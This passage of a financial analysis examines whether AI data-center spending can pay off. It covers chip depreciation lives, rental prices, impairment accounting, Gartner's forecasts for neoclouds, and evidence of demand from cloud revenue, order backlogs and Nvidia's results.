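Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, thinks these depreciation periods are too long. In November 2025 he estimated that the largest technology companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 through 2028, or roughly $59 billion a year. *Michael Burry Says Nvidia Has Bigger Problems Than Jensen Huang* (Duprey, 2026) reports that a year after that estimate, when Huang's resignation was worrying Nvidia's investors, Burry pointed to its customers' depreciation as the bigger problem. If those customers had to report lower profits, they might buy fewer chips.

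The companies reply that old chips are still useful. Nvidia said in November 2025 that chips it had shipped six years earlier were still fully in use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said this November that software can keep old hardware productive for longer (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). But a year earlier he had told an interviewer that Microsoft spread out its purchases to avoid getting stuck with four or five years of depreciation on one generation of chips.

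Rajgopal argues that even if a chip still works, the accounting may be wrong and the investment may earn too little. Suppose the $6 billion of chips last six years and earn $3 billion in the first year, then $2 billion, $1.2 billion, $0.7 billion, $0.4 billion and $0.2 billion. They earn 83% of their total in the first three years, but the company records only half of their cost in that time. It therefore overstates its early profits even though the six-year life is correct. The chips also earn only $7.5 billion in total, compared with $15 billion if they earned a steady $2.5 billion a year.

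Rents are better evidence than how long chips survive, because they show what customers will pay for an old chip. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, reports that recent rents for older chips are evidence against Burry's warning. There were signs of this in late 2025, when CoreWeave said a contract had ended and it had rented out the batch of Nvidia H100 chips again at 95% of the original price. But Amazon had cut its H100 rental price by 44% that June, less than three years after the chip came out.

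High rents during a chip shortage are also weak evidence of what rents will be afterward, because customers will pay for old chips while chips are scarce. If the buildout creates more capacity than customers need, old chips would probably lose their customers first, since they do less work for the same electricity. A power shortage can also shorten their lives, because an owner whose site has no spare electricity may scrap a profitable old chip to free up power for a new one that earns several times as much per watt.

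### A poor return doesn't always lead to a write-down

Gartner's claim that a low return would "almost certainly necessitate write-downs" is too strong under American accounting rules. A company that suspects a problem first adds up the cash it expects from an asset over its remaining life, without discounting later years. The company writes it down only if that total is less than the asset's book value.

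For example, a data center with a book value of $80 million that should bring in $90 million over its remaining life needs no write-down, although its owner will earn far less than 12%. If the owner expects only $60 million, it has to write the data center down to its market value, perhaps $50 million. Companies may also test a group of data centers together, so a good one can make up for a bad one. Owners could therefore earn disappointing returns on trillions of dollars of equipment for years without recording much impairment.

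A write-down doesn't use up cash either, because the company spent the money when it bought the asset. But it may lead investors to lower their forecasts, and lenders may refuse to renew a loan when the collateral is worth less than they thought.

### Neoclouds

Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030 because they face cost pressure and nothing sets them apart from one another. Unlike hyperscalers, neoclouds have no other businesses that could support years of AI losses.

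Gibson reports that Gartner expects spending on rented AI computing to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, or about 38% a year. Sommer considers this too slow for most providers to recover their investment before newer chips replace the current ones. To earn 12% a year on $100 of chips, a neocloud needs about $24 a year in rent after running costs if the chips last six years, but about $42 if they last three.

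Gartner's figure of $66 billion for the whole market is surprisingly low, though. OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages about $60 billion a year from 2027, and Anthropic pays SpaceX $15 billion a year at the current rate, so these two contracts alone could exceed it. Either Gartner's category leaves out much of what AI labs rent, or its analysts don't expect the labs to pay in full. If the category leaves out much of that spending, neoclouds that serve the labs have better prospects than the forecast implies.

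A neocloud can also lose its independence without going bankrupt. One that a hyperscaler buys at a good price counts toward the 80%, but its lenders might get all their money back. If most of the neoclouds that lose their independence are small, they could own far less than 80% of the computing power. The forecast is bad news for many neoclouds' shareholders, but it doesn't predict how much of the companies' debt will go unpaid.

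### How strong is the evidence of demand?

Customers want more computing power than they did a year ago. In the last quarter of 2025, cloud revenue grew from a year earlier by 24% at Amazon, 48% at Google and 39% at Microsoft's Azure. These figures include ordinary cloud services as well as AI. In January 2026 Amazon raised some of its prices for reserved AI chips by about 15%, which a company with idle chips would be unlikely to do.

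Gartner may also be underestimating what customers pay for AI models. It expects spending of $28 billion on generative AI models and $30 billion on AI agents and assistants in 2026, according to a table in IT之家. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $56 billion in the first nine months of the year, nearly as much as Gartner expects all companies worldwide to take in from both categories over the full year. Gartner's forecast is already out of date unless it counts some of the labs' revenue as software, which it probably does.

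Order backlogs are weaker evidence, despite their size, because they measure only what customers have promised to pay. Microsoft had $625 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of 2025, and Oracle now has $664 billion. About 45% of each comes from OpenAI, so roughly $580 billion of these orders depends on a company with annualized revenue of about $50 billion.

Nvidia's revenue is the most commonly cited figure. On November 17, 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centers supplied about 93% of the revenue, or $108 billion.

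Nvidia's record quarter is strong evidence that data center owners expect demand and can still pay for chips. But their payments to Nvidia are capital spending, which belongs on the cost side of Gartner's calculation, so higher Nvidia sales raise the amount that AI customers eventually have to pay. Nvidia's data center revenue was about four times OpenAI and Anthropic's combined third-quarter revenue of $27 billion. That comparison exaggerates the imbalance because other companies also use Nvidia's chips to make money, but the labs' revenue is much better evidence than Nvidia's of what customers will pay for AI.

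Lower chip prices could also close part of the gap between AI revenue and spending. Nvidia's results show that it keeps 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit. If competition forced it to charge less, data center owners could build the same computing power for less money and would need less revenue to earn a return. Nvidia's shareholders would lose, as would anyone who had borrowed against chips bought at the old price.
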